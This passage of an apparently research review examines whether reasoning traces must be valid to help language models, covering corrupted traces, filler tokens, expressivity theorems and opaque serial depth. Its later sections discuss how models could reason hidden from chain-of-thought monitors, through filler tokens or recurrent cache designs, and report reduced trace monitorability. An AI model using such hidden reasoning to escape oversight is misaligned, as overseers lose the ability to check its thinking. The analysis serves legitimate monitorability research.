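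A second training run of the swapped model gave scores within two points of these. The paper reports only one run with no trace, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that swapped traces helped. In the small maze models, however, they raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes only rearrange a fixed grid, whereas longer arithmetic problems require more steps in sequence. That might explain why the swapped model fails at 20 operations, but not why it does worse at 10 operations than the model with no trace.

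The swapped model's published traces include one for a question about a shark's bones and one for a question about the animals in a newt house. Both traces are about canned peas and canned broth, and they differ only in the letters they use as names. Both answers, 11 and 7, are correct. During training, nothing about a problem indicated which unrelated trace would follow it, so a model that always picks the most likely next token may well settle on a stock trace. A stock trace is close to filler, and this model gained nothing from it.

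### Why scrambled openings did so little harm

To make a shuffled trace, Puduppully and colleagues took the first sentences of a correct trace and put all their tokens in random order as a single block. In the manatee problem, the 30% setting scrambles the two sentences that define 18 and 21 and leaves the other three unchanged. Because the block always ends at the end of a sentence, the share of tokens scrambled differs from the percentage in the setting's name. The 10% setting, for example, scrambles 21% of the tokens.

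The models learned to write a jumble followed by ordinary sentences. The checker rejected every trace because it can't parse the jumble. Even so, the 10% model matched the model with correct traces, and the 30% model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model with no trace.

The traces were still about the problem. The jumble contains the right names and values, and the sentences after it are intact. In one published trace, the jumble includes 13, the correct number of supermarkets on Wall Street. That number isn't given in the problem and takes several steps to work out, and the first ordinary sentence after the jumble uses it. In another trace, the model took the wrong number from the jumble, did all the later arithmetic correctly and gave a wrong answer. This suggests the answer depended on the written steps, although nobody edited the traces to test it.

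The scrambled part is also the easiest part of the derivation. The model with no trace solved every test problem with up to four operations, so a model can probably work out the first few quantities whether or not it writes them legibly. Heavier shuffling also scrambles steps that the model can't do unaided, and accuracy falls. The scores at 75% and 100% are near zero partly because those models mostly never stop writing on the longest problems.

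### Correct answers after invalid traces

The model trained on correct traces also wrote invalid ones, mostly on problems longer than any in its training.

| Operations | Correct answers | Those with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, about half of these 750 traces (384) pass every check that a reader could make without going back to the problem. They define the names they use and their sums are right, but nearly all of them use a quantity that the problem doesn't call for at that point.

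Most of these answers were correct by luck. In 377 of the 384 traces, a step used the wrong input. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, as when a trace used the number of cells in an owl instead of the number of organs and both were 0. In another 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In one rarer case, the model miscounted the animals in a park, but the answer depended only on the difference between that count and the count plus five, so the error cancelled.

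In cases like these, the written steps lead to the stated answer and the model may well have followed them, so these cases are poor evidence that it reached the answer another way. In ordinary arithmetic, where fewer quantities are zero or equal, the same mistakes would more often have produced wrong answers.

Validity also still predicted correctness well. By the paper's counts, 94% of valid traces at 23 operations had a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

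These models were weaker than the originals. On problems with 23 operations, Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions were correct with a valid trace, while Puduppully and colleagues got 39.7% with the same recipe. The accuracy of Puduppully and colleagues' models also varied by about ten points between runs, but the share of correct answers with an invalid trace was steadier, at 29% to 32% in three runs.

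### Did the model choose its steps?

Ye and colleagues trained their models on traces with no unnecessary steps, so the models could have learned by imitation to leave such steps out. The researchers interpret the models' short solutions as planned, because the models seem to have worked out in advance which quantities they would need.

To test this, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, its traces contained 2.5 unneeded quantities on average, and only 40% contained none, compared with 99.9% for the usual model. The 40% overstates how often the model left out unneeded quantities, because 38% of the problems had none. The longer traces did not lower accuracy on the hardest problems, those with 23 operations, where this model answered 68.7% correctly, compared with 58.0% for the usual model.

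Their other test changed the question. In training, the question is always about the quantity at the end of the chain, such as the organs in a salt marsh, so a model that computes towards the end never takes an unnecessary step. If the question is instead how many salivary glands a manatee has, the last two steps are unnecessary. Changing the question raised the share of correctly answered problems with an unnecessary step from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model computed were on the way to the original question's answer, compared with only 18% to 28% of those it could have computed.

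The model usually adapted to the new question, since more than 90% of its correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues' conclusion that minimality fails this test is therefore too strong. However, the extra steps show that some of what looks like planning is a tendency to finish the chain.

### Wrong facts in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, took language models that had already learned English and trained them to answer questions from a supplied passage. One passage lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University. A correct trace names the type of question (here, something that happened "during" something else) and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names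 the wrong type and quotes the wrong fact. Both kinds of training example end with the right answer.

A small Llama model trained on incorrect traces labeled the relation "overlap", quoted a line about a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning on three sets of questions. CoTemp is about events that overlap in time, MARCO uses real search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions.

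| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

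Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows. Bhambri and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against the assumption that correct traces necessarily improve answers. But correct traces did worse than no trace in five rows. If correct traces rarely help on a task, we can't learn much from that task about whether correctness is what makes traces help. Bhambri and colleagues also describe the 8-billion-parameter model as consistent with the smaller ones, although incorrect traces went from best to worst on the same questions.

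The incorrect traces may not always have been incorrect, either. By the paper's scoring, the two small models trained on incorrect traces still picked the right fact on 57% and 74% of CoTemp questions. Even the wrong facts came from the question's passage, so these traces were much more related to the problem than a search of another maze would be.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether trace accuracy was associated with answer accuracy in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant association (χ² = 0.34 and 2.93, with a threshold of 3.84) and concluded that the two are independent. But a non-significant result doesn't establish independence, and the larger value, 2.93, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09.

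In a separate study, 100 people rated reasoning traces for CoTemp questions, with 25 people rating each of four kinds. They gave the short correct traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand the model's conclusion, and gave DeepSeek-R1's long traces 3.31. Yet fine-tuning on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models. The traces that teach a model best may therefore be hard for people to follow. The raters couldn't see what any model had computed, so their scores measure how clear a trace seems, not whether it is faithful.

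### Corrupted mathematics

Before the maze study, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, had already tried damaging traces in a much larger model. They took 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in various ways before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

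| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The paper concludes that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Most of the gain survived a great deal of false arithmetic, but randomising every digit ruined the model, so the numbers must matter somewhat.

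The last row is the closest to the maze experiment, but it had the opposite result. After training on steps from other problems, the model did much worse than it had before any fine-tuning. It wrote phrases like "Alternatively, consider a different approach" before it had tried any approach. It also did worse than the model trained on steps from the right problem in random order, which suggests that relevance matters as well as order. The comparison with mazes isn't exact, because a swapped maze trace is one coherent search, while these traces were pieced together from separate steps. The study didn't test whole traces borrowed from other problems.

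Kambhampati and colleagues cite this work to support their view that traces can help without being semantically correct. They mention the false arithmetic but not the steps from other problems, which are evidence against extending the maze result to this model.

Later work also finds that traces with wrong answers can be good training material. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned models on either 22,222 traces with correct answers or 25,778 with incorrect ones. In mathematics, the incorrect traces gave most of the improvement that the correct ones did, and correctness also made little difference in science and coding. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces from a stronger model could train a model better than correct solutions written by people, even when the traces ended in wrong answers. The proposed reason is that text from a similar model is closer to what the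 model being trained would write anyway. Both studies sorted traces by their final answers, and a trace with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of sound steps about the right problem.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found much more damage in a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B. They corrupted training examples by introducing an error into one equation of a school mathematics solution and carrying it through the later steps. The model's score, which counts a question as solved if either of two attempts is right, fell from 43.6% with correct training examples to 13.8% when every example was corrupt. But that average includes examples that taught wrong final answers. Examples with wrong steps and the right answer, the combination that matches the maze study, did the least damage.

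Reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought the corrupted models back to about 60%, about the same as the model that had started from correct traces. Misra and colleagues also started a model from just eight short examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, that model reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning with no examples. They think the model learns the layout of a solution from the examples and the method from reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but they scored only the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the traces became valid again.

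### Searches with steps missing

*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of these studies, randomly shortened A* traces during training. Each time a maze came up, the amount removed was chosen anew. In 45% of cases the model trained on the whole trace. Otherwise the trace lost its "close" lines; its "close" lines and all the costs; both of these and a random 30% of the "create" lines; or, in 5% of cases, everything. The trained model could solve mazes with or without writing a trace.

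The researchers sampled 64 attempts at each of 1,000 new mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and counted a maze as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Training | Output | Mazes solved | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | Plan | 54.1% | None |
| Complete traces | Trace and plan | 95.9% | 1,538 tokens |
| Shortened traces | Trace and plan | 99.5% | 854 tokens |
| Shortened traces | Plan | 91.8% | None |

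Kambhampati and colleagues overstate the case when they call this evidence of improvement with "wrong traces" and argue that removing steps destroys a trace's meaning. Removing steps leaves a correct but abridged record of the search, in the right order and in the right maze. A strict checker would reject most of these traces, but a person could still learn from them where the search went.

In the last row of the table, which is more relevant to the maze study, the model trained on traces solved far more mazes than the plans-only model, even when it wrote no trace. Much of the benefit of traces can therefore come from training on them rather than from writing them while solving a maze, a possibility the maze study left open. However, Su and colleagues' traces were about the right maze, and nobody has shown that training on swapped traces would have the same effect.

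Su and colleagues also dropped random steps from worked solutions to math problems, with small gains. Mistral-7B rose from 16.9% to 18.6% when each step had a 10% chance of being dropped, and Llama-3-8B rose from 19.7% to at most 20.5%.

### The results side by side

Four of the experiments in the table below used material from other problems, and only the small maze models clearly gained from it. Studies of other tasks also found that a trace can be useful without being valid, but their traces kept a good deal of correct or relevant material.

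The evidence is also not fully independent, because Kambhampati co-wrote the maze, iGSM and question-answering studies, and Palod co-wrote the first two. The work on corrupted mathematics and on shortened searches shares no authors with the maze study.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, except for competition mathematics, where it shows average scores on four tests. The Dualformer figures are based on 64 attempts per maze.

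| Task and study | Model | Corruption | No-trace baseline | Correct traces | Corrupted traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, Stechly and colleagues | 380 million parameters, from scratch | Swapped | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Wilson mazes, same study | Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| iGSM, 15 operations, Puduppully and colleagues | 124 million parameters, from scratch | Swapped | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 |
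| iGSM, 15 operations, same study | 124 million parameters, from scratch | 10% shuffled | 24.7 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| CoTemp questions, Bhambri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong type and fact | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp questions, same study | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong type and fact | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics, Li, Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70% of digits randomised | 56.7 (no fine-tuning; the model still writes out its working) | 66.3 | 62.0 |
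| Competition mathematics, same study | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Steps from other problems | 56.7 (as above) | 66.3 | 44.5 |
| Random-wall mazes, Su and colleagues | 15 million parameters, from scratch | Parts of the search missing | 54.1 | 95.9 | 99.5 |

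## How can a token that says nothing help to compute an answer?

The small maze models may have gained from swapped traces because each extra token gives a transformer another position at which to compute. Dots add only extra positions, so they are the simplest case of this effect.

Each dot after a question has its own residual stream, where the model can process information copied from the question. At the answer position, the model can then read the results from the key-value cache. The dots are all the same token, but the model also has information about their positions, so it can do different computations at the tenth dot and the eleventh.

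### One dot for each sum

Suppose the question is whether any three of the numbers 2, 5, 3 and 9 add up to a multiple of 10. There are four ways to choose three of them, so we can put four dots after the question and assign one triple to each dot.

| Dot | Triple | Sum | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Third | 2, 3, 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5, 3, 9 | 17 | 7 |

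In one layer, attention at each dot averages its three numbers, which gives a third of their sum, and the feed-forward network turns this into the remainder. This happens at all four dots at once. In the next layer, the answer position attends to all the dots, and because one of them holds a 0, the model outputs "yes". Two layers are enough for any number of triples, as long as each triple has a dot.

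Without the dots, the model has to do this work at the positions of the numbers and at the answer position. It could add up the first triple at the position of the 3, because the 2 and the 5 come before it. The other three triples include the 9, so the model can only add them up at the position of the 9 or later. It might compute three sums at one position, but n numbers contain n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, which is 220 for 12 numbers and 161,700 for 100.

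### Steps that have to wait

A different problem uses the same numbers. The value starts at 2, and each step squares it, adds the next number and keeps the last digit. The first step gives 2² + 5 = 9. The second gives 9² + 3 = 84, which leaves 4. The third gives 4² + 9 = 25, which leaves 5.

Each step needs the digit from the step before. Suppose a step takes two layers. The first dot has its 9 after layer 2. The second dot can use that 9 from layer 3, so it has its 4 after layer 4, and the third dot has its 5 after layer 6. A 96-layer model that works through the chain in this order can do 48 steps. Another thousand dots won't help, because the 49th step would need a 97th layer.

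But if the model writes the 9 as a token, the 9 re-enters at the bottom layer, and the next step can use all 96 layers. The chain of steps can therefore grow with the length of the text. Dots let a model do more work in parallel, and written results also let it do more steps in sequence.

A model can compute some chains of steps partly in parallel. At one dot, it could compute what the second and third steps together do to each of the ten possible digits, without the result of the first step. If the model combines steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, it can finish a 48-step chain in about six rounds. So the way a person would solve a problem is a poor guide to how many layers a model needs. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

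### Two tasks that small models solved with filler

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small transformers can learn to use dots to compute. They trained a scaled-down Llama model with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million problems, starting from random parameters.

Their main task, 3SUM, is a harder version of the triples problem. Each item is a short list of digits, such as (0, 1), and the model has to say whether any three items add up to 0 modulo 10 in every place. The intended method uses one dot per pair instead of one per triple, so twelve items need 66 dots rather than 220. In one layer, each dot adds up its pair, and in the next it searches for a third item that completes the sum. With the single digits 2, 5, 3 and 9, for example, the dot for 2 and 5 gets 7 and then finds the 3, which brings the total to 10.

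With six items of three digits each, the model could learn the task with or without dots. With 12 items, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots, it reached 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, despite training for five times as many steps. With eight items, a gap in accuracy appeared once each item had six digits.

To check that the dots were doing the work, the researchers froze a model trained on 14 items and 184 dots, and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the intended method, because the researchers supplied about twice as many dots as there were pairs. On problems easy enough to solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. So on the hard problems, the answer did depend on the hidden states at the dots. (Brauer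 and colleagues have since recovered intermediate results from such positions in far larger models.)

In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs of items that add up to 0. The researchers shifted every digit by some amount, and only the last token of the question identifies which of ten sets of shifts they used, so the model can't start adding while it reads the items. The filler here was the question repeated with dots in between, which isn't strictly filler but adds no new information.

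| 2SUM-Transform | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |
| No intermediate tokens | 78.7% |
| Question repeated with dots | 93.6% |
| Chain of thought listing the unshifted items | 95.1% |

These are the best of five runs for each kind of data, and the runs varied a good deal.

Pfau and colleagues use logic to explain which problems should benefit from filler. The 3SUM question asks whether this statement is true, where i, j and k are three different items:

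∃i ∃j ∃k: x(i) + x(j) + x(k) = 0 modulo 10

The quantifier ∃ means "there is". A statement with three nested quantifiers has a quantifier depth of 3. An attention layer relates positions two at a time, so it is well suited to statements of depth 2. For a statement of depth k about n items, n^k dots would be enough to have one for each combination of k items. Pfau and colleagues therefore expect filler to help when the depth is greater than 2.

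The claim that a transformer without filler can't solve such problems is a conjecture. The size limit that Pfau and colleagues cite would allow a transformer with 10 million parameters to handle 10,000 items, but their model, which was larger, failed at 12 without filler. The failure may therefore have been due more to training than to what a model of that size could in principle compute.

### Learning to use the dots

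The successful 3SUM models needed unusual training. Half of their examples contained dots, and the other half contained a chain of thought with the sum of every pair written out in a fixed order. A model could learn from the written sums which pair to add at each position, and then add the same pair when that position held a dot.

When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy on 14 items stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as without dots. They also tried a chain of thought that used a triple's second digit only if the first digits added up to 0. Each step in this kind of reasoning depends on earlier ones, so dots can't imitate it in parallel. Dots didn't help in eight of nine runs, and the model in the ninth hardly used them.

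The training mix also complicates the comparison, because the models with dots had trained on helpful chains of thought and the 12-item models without dots had not. Training on traces can help by itself, as it did with Dualformer. But when the researchers added chains of thought to the training data for the model without dots on 2SUM-Transform, it did worse. This result and the frozen-model test make it unlikely that the training mix explains the whole gain.

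Most human reasoning resembles the second kind of chain of thought, which would explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. Some newer models do gain from filler without special training, so the difficulty of teaching a four-layer model to use it doesn't directly apply to them. Reinforcement learning seems to add little, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* let a model choose its own filler during reinforcement learning. The model's chance of getting a multiplication right at least once in eight attempts was only about one percentage point higher than when sampling without filler, and single attempts were hardly more accurate.

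### What the theorems prove

The precise results compare transformers with circuits of logic gates, in which all the gates in a layer also work at the same time. With enough dots, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a shallow, wide circuit can solve, but it still can't solve problems that need a deep circuit.

AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which turn on when more than a certain number of their inputs are on. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰ but not AC⁰.

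In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) consider transformers with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows with log n. What they can compute depends on how many bits they use for each number.

| Bits per number | With n^k dots, for any fixed k | Without dots |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exactly AC⁰ | Provably less than AC⁰, if the parameters can be chosen freely for each input length |
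| Growing with log n | Exactly TC⁰ | At most TC⁰, but nobody has proved that it is less |

In their construction, each dot represents one gate or one wire. The positional information encodes the wiring, so each gate's dot reads only its own inputs, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The proof that dots add power uses the reverse simulation. A circuit of limited size can simulate a transformer that has no dots, but AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits, so such a transformer cannot solve them. If a single efficient procedure has to generate the models for all input lengths, the proved gap is weaker, since it holds only for a given number of layers and requires more dots than any fixed power of n.

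A real model uses a constant number of bits, often 16. But log₂ n is also 16 for an input of about 65,000 tokens, so either row of the table could describe the model.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also get exactly TC⁰, but with one set of parameters for every input length. They assume precision that grows with log n, a small change to how each layer normalises its input, and an idealised form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions and averages any ties. Their proof writes the problem as a logical formula and assigns a dot to every combination of values for its variables. The triples problem with four numbers takes 4³ = 64 dots, because the proof also counts repeated numbers and different orders. Each further layer then evaluates a larger part of the formula at all the dots at once.

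Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that these results hold for ordinary softmax attention as well as the idealised kind, and that numerical precision and depth are the main things that change what a padded transformer can compute. It is still partly a conjecture that transformers without dots can't solve every problem in these classes. No one has worked out the smallest number of dots that a given problem needs. A construction that uses n² dots for a question of n tokens would need a million dots for a question of 1,000 tokens.

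Most theorists believe that some simple-sounding problems lie outside TC⁰, such as finding the result of a long series of reorderings, or whether a route connects two points in a network. If they are right, no practical number of dots will let a standard transformer solve these problems at every size. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can solve them by writing out intermediate steps. Changing the architecture also helps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer can solve the route problem if it repeats a block of layers about log n times, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that padded models with some recurrent layers can solve every problem in NC¹, a class that theorists believe is larger than TC⁰.

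The swapped-trace models' results don't contradict the theorems, even though a maze is a kind of network. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't rule out solving a 30 × 30 grid with a fixed number of layers.

The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. London and Kanade tried to teach parity to a two-layer transformer, and with only the final answer to learn from, it never did better than chance, with or without dots. They then added hints during training. At the first dot the model had to predict whether the string contained at least one 1, at the second whether it contained at least two, and so on. With these hints and the dots, it learned the task at lengths where the model without dots was guessing, from about 100 bits. (The model without dots had different hints, because its earlier positions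 can't see the whole string, so the hints may account for part of the gap.)

London and Kanade conclude that the risk of models using filler tokens for deceptive reasoning is limited, because the tokens help with only a restricted class of problems and models don't learn to use them from ordinary training data. The first reason still holds for standard transformers, but the second is weaker now that some models perform better with filler tokens without being taught to use them.

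### How much can a model compute between two words?

The theorems leave open how many sequential steps a real model can do before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to count them. They break a network down into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers or applies a function to one. The depth of a function f is then:

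depth(f) = the smallest possible length of the longest path from input to output, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute f

Adding up four numbers has depth 2, because two additions can happen at once and a third then adds their results. Adding up n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could replace almost any computation with a shallow circuit.

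To get the opaque serial depth, we mark some points in the computation as interpretable and take the greatest depth between one such point and those before it. In a standard transformer, every token counts as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of producing one token. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. These are the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

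| Model | Layers | Formula | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

According to the formulas, dots add little sequential computation. Doubling the length of the text with dots raises the bound for the smallest model by 8 steps out of more than 4,000, and only because attention has more positions to add up.

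Other architectures could do far more computation without writing it out as text. Some experimental models feed their final hidden state back into the first layer instead of turning it into a word. A thousand such steps would multiply the opaque serial depth by about a thousand. If a model could also store hidden states in a permanent memory and work on them again later, the depth would have no fixed limit.

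Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tighten the definition of an interpretable point. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output there, and no one may have added new kinds of output since or trained the model to treat the output as some other kind of data. They find that no openly available model that reasons in words exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. They use more powerful elementary operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so they count 73 steps rather than 169 for one common type of Gemma 3 1B layer. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much thinking fits between two words.

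### Do hard problems force a model to explain itself?

Korbak and colleagues argued that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the written trace, and opaque serial depth makes their argument more exact. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the model can do between two tokens, the model must write down something it uses later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as a likely example, because a good choice now depends on a long series of later choices and uncertain outcomes.

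The argument is sound for standard transformers, but it is hard to apply to a particular problem because nobody knows how many sequential steps most problems need. A four-layer model can solve 3SUM with dots in place of reasoning steps, even though the problem looks like a long search. For problems like that, the argument gives no reason to expect an informative trace.

How much filler tokens can help also depends on the architecture. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a design that passes each token through the same layers ten times but has room in the cache for only five sets of results. The sixth pass overwrites the results of the first. The next token's first pass can then read the results of the previous token's sixth pass, so information from late in one token's computation is available early in the next.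 In such a model, each extra filler token could add sequential steps, and the model could carry out a whole chain of reasoning while outputting only filler.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a commercial model works this way. Sheffield and colleagues report that the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are much less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models, and suggest that greater depth may be part of the reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert tested several OpenAI models on long chains of small calculations with reasoning switched off. Astra had a 50% success rate on chains about seven times as long as those GPT-4 could solve at that rate, and about four times as long as the next best model's. In later versions of the test designed to block statistical shortcuts, its lead was still roughly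 threefold. These results don't show what the architecture is, because Astra may fit more steps into a similar depth or combine steps in parallel, as in the example with the digits.

If a standard transformer solves a problem that requires more sequential steps than its depth allows, its tokens have to vary with the problem and carry results that the model needs later, so the answer depends on them. Fixed filler can't be enough, and neither can a stock trace like the one about canned peas that the iGSM model wrote for different questions.

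A person may still misread the tokens, as with the Catalan program that adds ten to every number. The trace can also be sparse. The 96-layer model in the earlier example could write one digit every 48 steps, and a reader would not see the steps in between.

The case for readability also assumes that models learn from human writing and keep using words in roughly their usual senses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this still holds for current reasoning models, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken it, because that training rewards tokens for being useful to the model. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately left this assumption out of their measure of depth, because they wanted a figure that developers could calculate before training starts. A model's measured depth therefore stays the same even if its trace becomes garbled during ordinary training.

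Even a readable intermediate result may not show how the model reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and revises it in rounds. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model's best guess changed, but not why.

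## Do current language models compute over tokens that say nothing?

Researchers found that filler tokens didn't help the large models of 2023. Some later models do arithmetic noticeably better after a count from 1 to 100, though many others still gain nothing. It is less clear whether the models that improve are computing over the filler, because one model kept its gain even when the filler tokens had no access to the question.

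In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps merely by giving a model more positions to compute at. They replaced the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with a run of "..." tokens, ranging in length from zero to the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some.

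Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of a chain of thought. That is fair for this model, but most of the tests left filler little room to help, because even the real chain of thought added more than five points on only one of them. On that test, a set of algebra word problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. A follow-up at Redwood Research, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 either, though Pfau and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently.

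### Thirteen models and a count to 100

Vatsal Baherwani, Tom Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda tested 13 newer models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then asks a new question. In the filler condition, a count from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) separates every question from its answer, including in the examples. Where possible, the researchers began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it had to answer immediately. The baseline is the same prompt without the counts.

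They used three tasks, with 1,000 problems each. One is multiplying two four-digit numbers. Another is working out nested expressions such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % means the remainder after division, so the answer is 6. (The real expressions have five to seven operations.) The third is counting how many variables a piece of code assigns a value to, which most of the models found too easy to be informative. These are the percentages of correct answers on the first two, without and then with the count:

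| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
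| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably mostly an artefact. The asterisks mark models whose providers don't let users write the start of the reply, so these models could reason in words first despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded the replies that did, which tend to be for harder problems. When they asked Opus 4.5 to write the count itself, it reasoned in words on 61% of the arithmetic problems and got 67.4% of the rest right. When they forced it to answer immediately, it scored 57% to 58%. Opus 4.6 reasoned in words more often, about 90% of the time.

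The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the largest improvement, but the largest among the ten models in the table that had to answer at once is 11.2 points, for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic. Three of the ten gained clearly on arithmetic, and more gained on multiplication. The paper describes its error margins as 95% intervals, but their size matches a single standard error for 1,000 problems, so a change of two or three points may well be noise. GPT-5.5 was already so close to perfect that we can learn little about it from this test.

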